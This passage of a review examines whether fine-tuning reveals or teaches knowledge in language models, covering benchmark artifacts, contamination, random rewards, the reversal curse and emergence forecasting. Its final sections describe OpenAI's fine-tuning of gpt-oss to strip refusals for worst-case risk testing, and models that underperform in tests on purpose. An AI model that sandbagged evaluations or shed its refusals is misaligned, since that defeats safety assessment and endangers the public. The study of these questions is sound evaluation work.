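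Changing the test format suggests that the newer models' lead on MMLU came from practice with lettered multiple-choice questions, rather than from greater knowledge or memorization of the test. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers, the lead disappeared. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead in this format but gained one when the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options.

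Many of the older models had scored no better than guessing on MMLU before the practice. Some of what they gained was probably knowledge they could already show in another format, so a baseline that uses only lettered options would overstate how much was latent. The 100,000 practice questions may also have taught them something new. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a similar mismatch between formats within a single pretraining run. The model became competent at completing statements of facts after 70,000 steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at judging whether a statement is true much later.

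Model rankings agree more across benchmarks when every model is fine-tuned on each benchmark before being tested on it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average $\tau$ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. These figures may slightly overstate the effect, because the researchers excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd results, such as failing to improve many of the models.

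Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose giving models practice through reinforcement learning, first on a single solved example and then on the unsolved test questions, where the model is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before this practice, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards the lead almost vanished, although a version trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

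A tester could train one copy of the model on the river questions and another on multiple-choice questions about an unrelated subject. If both copies' river scores rise by about the same amount, the gain came from practice with the test format. The second copy may still be recalling facts about rivers when it answers, so the tester should also check whether the original model could already give those answers when asked without lettered options.

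### Shortcuts in multiple-choice questions

People who write multiple-choice questions often leave clues in the options, such as making the correct one longer and more carefully worded. On the WMDP biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, a model that starts out guessing could gain 21 points just by learning to choose the longest option. Splitting the facts into independent training and test sets doesn't prevent this, because the questions in both sets contain the same kinds of clues.

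Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that a model can reason incorrectly and still earn a reward, by luck or because it favors certain options. Suppose the reasoning is wrong in 60% of attempts and a quarter of these still end on the right option. Then 15% of all attempts earn a reward despite bad reasoning. These make up 27% of the rewarded attempts if good reasoning always leads to the right option, and more if it doesn't. Adding options reduces the share of lucky guesses, and making the wrong options more plausible makes it harder for bad reasoning to reach the right one.

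To measure shortcuts directly, the tester can show the model only the answer options, without the question, before and after fine-tuning. If accuracy rises from, say, 25% to 40%, the model has learned something about how the options are written. This test can slightly overstate the problem, since a model that knows the subject may guess the question from the options. Still, the test does find questions that need little knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did much better on questions answerable from the options alone than on the rest.

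Subtracting the score without the question from the full score would remove too much, because some of the questions that a shortcut solves are also ones the model knows. If it recalls a share $k$ of the answers and shortcuts solve a share $s$ of the others, its score is

$$A = k + (1-k)s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{A-s}{1-s}.$$

If shortcuts work equally well on known and unknown facts, a model that scores 70% with the question and 40% without it would recall 50% of the answers, not the 30% difference between the scores. Open questions avoid the problem.

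### The distribution of answers

A model can also learn from training examples which answers are common. Zhong, Friedman and Chen showed how much this can contribute to accuracy in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021). They used LAMA, a benchmark with up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's manufacturer. They left BERT's weights unchanged and used training facts to optimize a few vectors in the prompt for each relation. None of the training facts were in the test, yet accuracy rose from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6% with the optimized ones.

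A version of BERT with random weights, and therefore no stored knowledge, still answered about 20% of the test questions correctly after fine-tuning on the same training facts. The original BERT reached about 52%. A simple word-counting classifier that had seen only the training facts scored 24.6%, partly by learning that the maker of a product is often in its name, as with the BMW M Coupe.

The results for individual relations show where the random model's score came from.

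| Relation | BERT, handwritten prompt | BERT, optimized prompt | Random model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4% | 86.3% | 72.3% |
| Record label | 9.6% | 45.5% | 37.5% |
| Administrative region | 23.3% | 41.4% | 0.6% |
| Place of birth | 21.1% | 20.6% | 6.4% |

The answer to about 72% of the continent questions is "Antarctica", and the random model got all of its correct answers by answering "Antarctica" every time. Most of BERT's 61-point gain could also have come from giving that answer. The 18-point gain on administrative regions is much better evidence of stored knowledge, because the random model scored almost zero on them. For birthplaces, where the answers are more varied, the optimized prompt didn't help.

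On the test set used for the comparison, BERT scored 30.6% with handwritten prompts and 51.9% after fine-tuning, a gain of 21.3 points. The random model gained 19.8 points. Subtracting its gain from BERT's leaves only 1.5 points, which understates the contribution of stored knowledge because BERT had already got many of the easily guessed answers right with handwritten prompts. Zhong and colleagues provide a better comparison by setting aside every question that a model fitted only to the training facts could answer. On the remaining questions, optimized prompts raised accuracy from 24.3% to 33.0%. The researchers acknowledge that other patterns in the training data might still predict some of these answers.

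One sign of this problem is that a model gives a common answer more often than that answer is correct. Adding the word "a" to the prompt "has the position of" made BERT answer "bishop" in 50.9% of cases instead of 9.5%, although "bishop" was correct in 27.3%. A tester can guard against this by computing accuracy separately for each possible answer and averaging the results. If a test covers rivers that flow into 20 different lakes, a model that always names the same lake would score only 5%, even if most of the rivers flow into that lake.

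### Inference from related facts

A model may work out an answer from other facts it has stored. If it has stored which town a river ends in and which lake that town is on, it can name the lake without having stored the link between river and lake. Fine-tuning may teach it to combine the two facts. Zhong and colleagues give the example of inferring Barack Obama's nationality from his birthplace, Honolulu, and the country Honolulu is in. They also describe earlier work in which BERT tended to predict that people with Italian-sounding names came from Rome.

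On a version of LAMA without such helpful names, accuracy was 21.8% with handwritten prompts and 38.4% with optimized ones, both about 10 points lower than on the full benchmark. Optimizing the prompts raised accuracy by 16.6 points on this version and 17.5 on the full benchmark, so inference from names raised both full-benchmark scores but explains little of the gain from optimization.

The tester can look for inference by asking about exceptions, such as people with Italian names who were born in Argentina. A model that relies on the name will usually get these wrong, while a model that has stored the birthplace can get them right. For the rivers, the tester can also ask where each one ends and which lake that town is on. If nearly all the newly correct answers are for rivers where the model knows both facts, it is probably inferring those answers. They come from stored knowledge, but they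 are not evidence that the model had stored the fact the question asks for.

### Memorized test questions

Benchmarks are often on the internet, so pretraining data may include the test questions and answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues checked for this by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

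Qwen's memorized answers are latent information if the model doesn't give them until after fine-tuning. But MATH-500 is meant to measure whether a model can solve problems, and remembering that an answer is 7 is little evidence that it can. With factual questions, memorization is harder to separate from the knowledge being tested. A model that learned from a quiz where a river flows knows the fact as well as if it had read it in an encyclopaedia, but a model that remembers only that the answer to a certain question is C doesn't know the fact. Reordering the options and rewording the question would usually distinguish the two cases.

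Another check is to ask the model for the recorded answer instead of a solution. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) did this for a life-science benchmark in which a model predicts outcomes already recorded in a database. In the 238 cases where the model gave a definite answer when asked to recall the record, its recalled answers were right 83.6% of the time and its predictions were right 84.9% of the time. The two answers agreed in 93.7% of cases. The predictions may therefore have been mostly recall.

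Wang and Heckel found that practice brings the base model level with its fine-tuned versions, but memorization may explain some of that gain too. They relied heavily on Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500, and the model may have recalled problems it had already seen. They saw a similar pattern with Llama models, however, so memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Gains from random rewards

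According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, or harmed them. Because random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, the training can't have taught Qwen the solutions. Contamination became a leading explanation for Qwen's gain.

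To test whether memorization was responsible, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The researchers conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. Format may explain some of the rest. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, but the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

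More recent experiments suggest that contamination isn't the only explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B on generated arithmetic problems. They trained two checkpoints on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. One came from the end of the main stage of pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after the model had begun training on more carefully selected data. Depending on which checkpoint had generated the answers, the earlier one improved by an average of 0.6 or 2.9 points, and the later one by 4.5 or 13.7. In its best run, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80%.

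In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The prompts contained no problems to learn from, so the training seems to have made the model more likely to use an ability it already had. They therefore propose using random rewards to look for dormant abilities without the risk of teaching the model the answers.

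The best runs should be interpreted with caution, because selecting them by test score adds information about correct answers that the rewards did not supply. Choosing one run out of 32 adds at most $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits, which is hardly enough to teach a model arithmetic. A large gain in the best run is still good evidence of an existing ability, but weak evidence of what a typical run would do. This difference between best and typical runs may also explain part of the disagreement with Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who looked for *reliable* gains and found none. Random rewards are less promising for separate facts, since they are as likely to reinforce a wrong answer as the right one.

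### Dividing a 30-point gain

Several of these causes usually act together. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on multiple-choice questions about some rivers, then tests it on 200 four-option questions about other rivers. The invented scores below compare the best prompt with fine-tuning. The last row uses the formula for shortcuts, where $A$ is the score under lenient grading and $s$ is the score without the question.

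| Measurement | Best prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 46% | 76% |
| Score under lenient grading | 55% | 76% |
| Score with the question removed | 25% | 40% |
| Estimated share of answers recalled | 40% | 60% |

Lenient grading accounts for 9 of the 30 points, because the model had already given those answers in a form that the original grader rejected. The other 21 come from better shortcuts and more recall, but how they split depends on which the tester counts first. If the tester counts shortcuts first, recall is still at 40%, so the better shortcuts apply to the other 60% of the questions and add $0.60 \times 15 = 9$ points. If the tester counts recall first, it has already risen to 60%, so the shortcuts apply to only 40% of the questions and add $0.40 \times 15 = 6$ points.

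| Source of the gain | Shortcuts counted first | Recall counted first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 9 | 9 |
| Shortcuts | 9 | 6 |
| Recalled facts | 12 | 15 |
| **Total** | **30** | **30** |

Neither order is more correct, because the model can now answer some questions both ways. The estimates are also noisy. With 200 questions and independent errors, the 20-point rise in the share recalled has a standard error of about 8 points. The 12 to 15 points for recalled facts are what remains after subtracting the effects of format and shortcuts, so they could still include lakes the model named because they were common in the training data, answers it inferred from related facts, and test questions it had memorized.

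## Stored knowledge that fine-tuning fails to reveal

Little or no gain from fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model lacks the facts being tested. A model can reproduce a fact word for word in one context but fail to use it in an answer, even after extensive training on similar questions. Fine-tuning fails to reveal other facts because the training examples are unsuitable or because the training itself interferes with recall.

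### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

The clearest case comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, in Part 3.1 (2023) of the series that also produced the estimate of 2 bits per parameter. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving the person's birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work. The sentences always came in the same order, and the person's full name appeared only in the first. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on these biographies alone, for 540 passes. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

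When the pretrained model read a biography, it predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about held-out people. Its accuracy on birth dates was 33%. Always answering "New York" would get 13.7% of the workplaces right, and if the model did no better than that, it answered only about 3% of the remaining questions correctly.

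Poor settings don't explain the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li tried full fine-tuning and many sizes of LoRA, and repeated the experiment with a 682-million-parameter model and 1,350 passes through the text. Full fine-tuning taught the model nearly all the answers in the training set, but this didn't carry over to questions about other people. Changing the pretraining text did improve the model's answers to those questions.

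| Pretraining text for each person | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One biography in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography in random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings in the standard order | 41% |
| Five rewordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked Meta to the combination of Anya Briar Forger's birth date, birthplace, university and major rather than to her name, so a question that gives only her name doesn't trigger the association. Birth dates did better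 because they came straight after the name. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could identify almost all the facts as soon as the model had read the name.

If this explanation is right, the model might have done better had fine-tuning trained it to recite the biography before answering instead of answering immediately. A tester who finds no stored knowledge after training a model to give short answers should also try training it to write out what it remembers first.

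Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning. Accuracy on questions about the other half rose to 86.6%, although each person still had only one biography. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) reports that such mixed training helps the model recall facts without storing more of them. The model learns to represent a person in much the same way in a question as in a biography, so it can answer the question using what it learned from the biography.

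Real pretraining text is more varied than one biography per person, and varied text about some people can make facts about others easier to extract. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. A large model has been trained on many accounts of famous people, so it may well store facts about obscure people in a usable form too. But adding general English text did not have this effect, so the benefit may not extend to material that always appears in one fixed format, such as the entries in a medical catalogue.

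Learning by rote doesn't always make facts inaccessible. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model invented facts by joining each name to its answer with a meaningless token. They then fine-tuned it for one epoch on ordinary questions about some of these facts. The average probability of the correct answer for the other facts rose from 0.18 to 0.79, and eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters showed similar improvements. The results probably differ from those for the biographies because these models had already been through ordinary pretraining and because each answer stood right next to the name, as the birth dates did.

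### Whether an unreachable fact is stored

Researchers can disagree about whether a model has stored a fact that no ordinary fine-tuning can get out of it. One view is that the model has stored the fact because its weights would be different if the fact were different. Deeb and Roger use this standard for unlearning, and the biography model meets it, since it correctly completes the sentence about Anya's employer. Another view is that a model that can only complete a familiar passage has memorized text without gaining knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish memorizing from extracting in this way. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) describes earlier work that puts a fact outside a model's "knowledge boundary" if no phrasing elicits it.

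The first answer is better suited to a test for latent knowledge. Under the second, a model could gain knowledge without any change to its weights, because someone thought of a better prompt. But the first answer leaves open how to get the fact out, and whether that is possible in practice. Reporting both findings is more useful, for instance that the model completes the original sentence but can't answer the question after fine-tuning on data about 50,000 other people.

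### Facts that work in only one direction

A model may also store a fact in a way that lets it answer one question but not the reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Given a description, the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but never if they had put the name first. After name-first training, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

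Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but this variety, which helped with the biographies, made no difference here when the order stayed the same. Different training settings, a larger dataset and extra facts stated in both orders did not help either. Yet models can easily reverse a fact if it is in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity in only 33%. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text stated each fact in each order.

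In 2026, Calderon and colleagues used the multiple-choice questions in WikiProfile to challenge the interpretation that the model never learned the reversed fact. Almost all of the 13 models they tested did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. When they could choose from a list, nine did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it.

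A model can recognize the correct answer to a reverse question using only the forward association. If a question asks for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and lists Tom Cruise as an option, the model can recall who Tom Cruise's mother is and see that the names match. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found little evidence that models store a fact in a single form that works in both directions. Even in models that could answer reverse questions, their measurements suggested that the two directions were stored separately. The multiple-choice results therefore show that the information is in the weights, but the model may have no direct association from the parent to the child.

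The reversal curse is not a fixed limit either. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing the fine-tuning data. Their method changes how a model learns new facts, so it may not help with facts that a model has already stored in one direction. For those facts, the tester can reverse the question. A model that can't name a river flowing into a certain lake may still name the lake when asked where the river flows.

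### Facts that prompting can reach but fine-tuning doesn't use

Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuned models use facts they could already state when prompted. They optimized prompts to find which of LAMA's 34,000 facts each model could state, then built a new task from only those facts. For a question about where Barack Obama graduated, the model had to pick a statement naming Harvard over others with the wrong person, university or relation. They fine-tuned each model on 60% of the facts it could state and tested it on the rest.

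If a model can give a share $a$ of all facts and gets a share $u$ of the task questions right, the facts divide into

$$\underbrace{1-a}_{\text{not given}},\qquad \underbrace{a(1-u)}_{\text{given but not used}},\qquad \underbrace{a\,u}_{\text{used}}.$$

Larger models could state more facts, but the share they could state but not use in the task barely changed between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. The smallest model could state 34% of the facts, and only the largest could use that many. Training on more facts or more wrong statements did not close the gap. All the models did much worse when the test facts involved relations that were not in the training facts.

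The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Optimized prompts can produce correct answers by encoding which answers are common, as Zhong and colleagues showed with "Antarctica", so some of the facts that the models seemed to know may have been guesses. The task was also strict, because each question had several hundred wrong statements and a model failed if it preferred any of them. A model with an independent 0.1% chance of preferring each of 300 wrong statements would fail on 26% of the questions. Still, the results suggest that a new task can make known facts look absent, so a tester should fine-tune on plain questions that cover every type of fact in the test.

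### Training that hides facts

Fine-tuning can also suppress the facts it is supposed to bring out. Ghosal and colleagues showed this in a controlled version of their experiment on little-known facts. They collected questions about which sport a person plays, what a person's occupation is and which country a place is in, and kept only those with the answers "soccer", "actor" and "USA". They fine-tuned one copy of a model on questions about popular subjects and another on questions about obscure ones, then tested both on questions with different answers.

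The original model scored 20.1% zero-shot. Training on popular subjects raised this to 44.5%, but training on obscure ones raised it to only 37.4%. Both training sets had the same three answers, so the difference came from how well the model knew the subjects. A tester who chose the obscure set would have seen a gain of 17 points instead of 24. The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects but differed on the less popular ones, where latent knowledge is most likely.

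Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a model that has only one layer. Let $S$ be how strongly a name on its own points to the correct answer, and $A$ how much attention the model pays to the name. For some constant $d$, the model gives a wrong answer if

$$A \le \frac{d}{S}.$$

A fact stored half as strongly therefore needs twice as much attention. Training on obscure facts lowers the attention to names in every question of the same type, so the model stops recalling the weakest facts first, although the weights that store them may not have changed. Including some popular facts in the training data counteracts this. In the tests on real question sets, training on a random half of the questions worked almost as well as training on the most popular half.

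The answers in the training set also affect how much stored knowledge fine-tuning reveals. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports that fine-tuned models overuse rare answers that appeared in the training set and underuse common answers that hardly appeared there. Beyond a certain point, the harm from this bias outweighs the benefit of fine-tuning.

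Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that the loss of recall caused by fine-tuning can be temporary. They pretrained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped only with those in B. Recall of the facts in A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly eroded. The fine-tuning data never included A, so the facts that came back must have remained stored while the model could not recall them.

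In a simplified version of the model, the internal state $h_a$ for an old fact $a$ initially changes at the rate

$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the names have in common and $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together towards the new answers. The model can still tell them apart internally, but its output favors the wrong answers. Subtracting the shared shift removed the collapse in a small model, and removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained one.

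A tester who measured recall only during the collapse would wrongly conclude that the facts were gone. Testing after every epoch makes this mistake less likely. Choosing training rivers that flow into a wide range of lakes should also help, since the collapse occurred only when the new answers were concentrated in one group.

A second round of fine-tuning can check for this kind of damage. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) took checkpoints of a model as it learned new facts, trained each one briefly on half of the old facts, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps of the new training, and still 96% for the final one.

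### Too little training

Testers can also miss stored facts by using too few examples. Wu, Das and colleagues trained a model to memorize 100 facts about authors over 20 epochs. It then answered 76% of reworded questions after training on one question, and 98% after training on 50. After only three epochs of memorization, the model could give 48% of the answers in the original format, and it answered just 35% of reworded questions after training on 50. Weakly stored facts may therefore stay hidden even with enough examples to reveal stronger ones.

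The learning rate and the number of updates can cause the same problem. If the model hasn't learned the answers in its training set, the training was too weak, and a low score on held-out facts is uninformative. This is a useful first check, but passing it is not enough, because the biography model learned its training answers almost perfectly and still failed on other people. Poor demonstrations, which held back some of the password-locked models, can also limit the gain. Some models may also be built to respond poorly to this kind of training, or tend to do so.

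### Why absence is harder to establish

If fine-tuning brings out held-out facts, and the tester has ruled out guessing, leaks and shortcuts, those facts were in the weights. It doesn't matter how many others the method missed. For a failure, this matters a great deal. Suppose a fact is as likely as not to be in the model. Let $s$ be the chance that the model answers correctly after fine-tuning if it has stored the fact, and $f$ the chance if it hasn't. After a wrong answer, the probability that the model has stored the fact is

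$$\frac{1-s}{(1-s)+(1-f)}.$$

Gekhman and colleagues' held-out accuracies of 14.1% for WeaklyKnown facts and 1.8% for Unknown facts give rough estimates of realistic values for $s$ and $f$. With these values, a correct answer raises the probability that the fact is stored from 50% to 89%, but a wrong answer lowers it only to 47%. If $s$ were 96.6%, as it was for the reworded and shuffled biographies, a wrong answer would lower the probability to about 3%.

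Testing more facts doesn't necessarily help, because a method can miss all of them for the same reason. For example, fine-tuning failed for the same reason on tens of thousands of people who each had only one biography.

A tester therefore needs to know how often the method works on facts that a comparable model is known to contain. The pretraining text should have stated those facts about as often, and in about as many ways, as the facts being tested, and the questions should ask for them in the same direction. Password-locked models are too easy to unlock to serve as a comparison for rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models failed to improve, which is better evidence that the knowledge was absent, because the same fine-tuning restored the knowledge of a circuit-broken model of the same size.

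## What a result can support in forecasts and safety assessments

A fine-tuning result can be useful even when nobody knows whether the training elicited an ability or taught it. A forecaster only needs a stable relation between how small models respond to training and what larger models can do without that training. In a safety assessment, how much the difference between latent and taught ability matters depends on who can change the model's weights.

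### Predicting when an ability will appear

On some tasks, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, then start to improve. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Scores from smaller models don't help predict when the improvement will start, because they are all at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models start to improve at a smaller scale than prompted ones, and that more fine-tuning data lowers the starting point further. They used this pattern to estimate when larger models would begin to succeed with only a few examples in the prompt.

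They measured scale by pretraining loss, $L$, which is lower for models that predict text better. For a model fine-tuned on $D$ examples, they assumed

$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\;0\big)+B,$$

where $B$ is roughly the score from guessing, $A$ is how steeply accuracy rises, and $E(D)$ is the loss at which it starts to rise. They then fitted an "emergence law",

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C,$$

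and set $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt to get the forecast. With the invented values $k = 0.005$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.8$, a model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples starts to improve at a loss of 2.16, and one fine-tuned on 500 at 1.99. The forecast for a five-example prompt is 1.81. The smallest useful training sets often had a few hundred examples, so the forecast depends on extending the curve well beyond the data.

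Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared its forecasts with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They used four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday matters) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true loss (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). They also refitted the law 18 times per task, leaving out some of the checkpoints or training sets.

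| Task | Error with all the data (nats) | Furthest successful forecast | Failed refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times the compute | 5 of 18 |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times | 2 of 18 |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times | 9 of 18 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times | 10 of 18 |

Some of these refits used only three checkpoints, so failures are not surprising, but the method often gave no warning of them. When the researchers left out only the last checkpoint for CommonsenseQA, the error rose from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The method's 90% interval for the error ran from 0.858 to 1.800, so a forecaster would have been confident in a wrong answer. The GSM8K figure is also slightly optimistic, because the forecast succeeded without the last four checkpoints but narrowly failed without the last three.

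They also tried the much harder programming benchmark APPS, on which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a model of the same family would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model of that size to test the prediction. The predicted point was only 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. An error of 0.1 nats at that scale would therefore change the predicted size by a factor of two or more, so the criterion for success is looser than it sounds.

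None of this shows that the small models had latent ability. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused anyway, and the forecast could be right in either case. On MMLU, the smallest form of LoRA lowered the starting point about as much as full fine-tuning did, which suggests that a small change to the model is enough to lower it. But practice with lettered options could have the same effect, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it greatly improved older models' MMLU scores.

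Later work has mostly discussed the method without retesting it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) names the fourfold range as a main limitation, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists the emergence law among several approaches to prediction. For comparison, Snell and colleagues cite an OpenAI forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute, but models were already improving on the task it covered. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) instead looks for measures on small models that correlate with large models' scores. These measures help a developer choose between training datasets but don't directly predict when an ability will first appear.

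A released model could also show an ability well before the emergence law predicts it for a prompted base model. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), training after pretraining often elicits latent abilities, so models with similar compute can perform very differently.

### Outsiders with and without the weights

Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of hazardous questions with the best prompt and 70% after fine-tuning on other questions. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can repeat the fine-tuning. The assessor should then plan for 70%, whether the extra 40 points came from elicitation or teaching. The distinction still affects how many people could reach 70% because, as Donoway and colleagues argue, elicitation tends to take fewer resources than teaching.

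If outsiders can only send prompts, the source of the 40 points matters much more. Anything fine-tuning taught exists only in the assessor's copy, so counting it would overstate the risk. Latent knowledge is also in the copy that the public uses, and someone might find a prompt that brings it out, though Hofstätter and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored programming ability in some models when prompting did not. The 70% is therefore a cautious planning figure rather than a prediction of what users will achieve. If someone steals the weights, the assessment for published weights applies instead.

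### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning on the 120-billion-parameter version, first to stop it from refusing requests and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology they trained it to use a web browser, and for cybersecurity they had it solve security puzzles.

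They compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, fine-tuning raised scores substantially. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' roughly 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

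Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and to the model no longer refusing. A model that stops refusing can give answers it had already stored as latent knowledge, while a browser supplies information that may never have been in the weights. Wallace and colleagues didn't separate stored knowledge from new information, and didn't need to, because an attacker could use both.

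Cybersecurity scores hardly changed. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it rarely gained from browsing. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and other general weaknesses. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and ways of choosing among several attempts, but none of these added more than four percentage points.

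OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. This conclusion holds only if real attackers would not do much better than OpenAI's researchers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets, better tools or further pretraining on the hazardous documents they had filtered out might have raised the scores.

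"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models that had not been fine-tuned in the same way, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with those models. The comparison therefore exaggerates the risk that gpt-oss added, which makes the finding of a small added risk more convincing. The absolute risk also matters because, as the paper points out, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one was only slightly more capable than the last.

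### When a test puts a limit on risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between the risk from what people could get a model to do and the risk from what the model might do by itself. Testing for the first risk depends mainly on whether the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time testers may well outmatch a lone attacker, but nobody can stand in for the entire research community, which will keep finding better ways to train and use a model. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict the model if necessary. The developer can't do this once the weights are public, so the gpt-oss result is mainly evidence about what attackers could do with the methods of 2025.

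The second kind of limit matters if a model might underperform in tests and then do better in use. Redwood Research's argument that fine-tuning would reveal the hidden ability requires three things to be true:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
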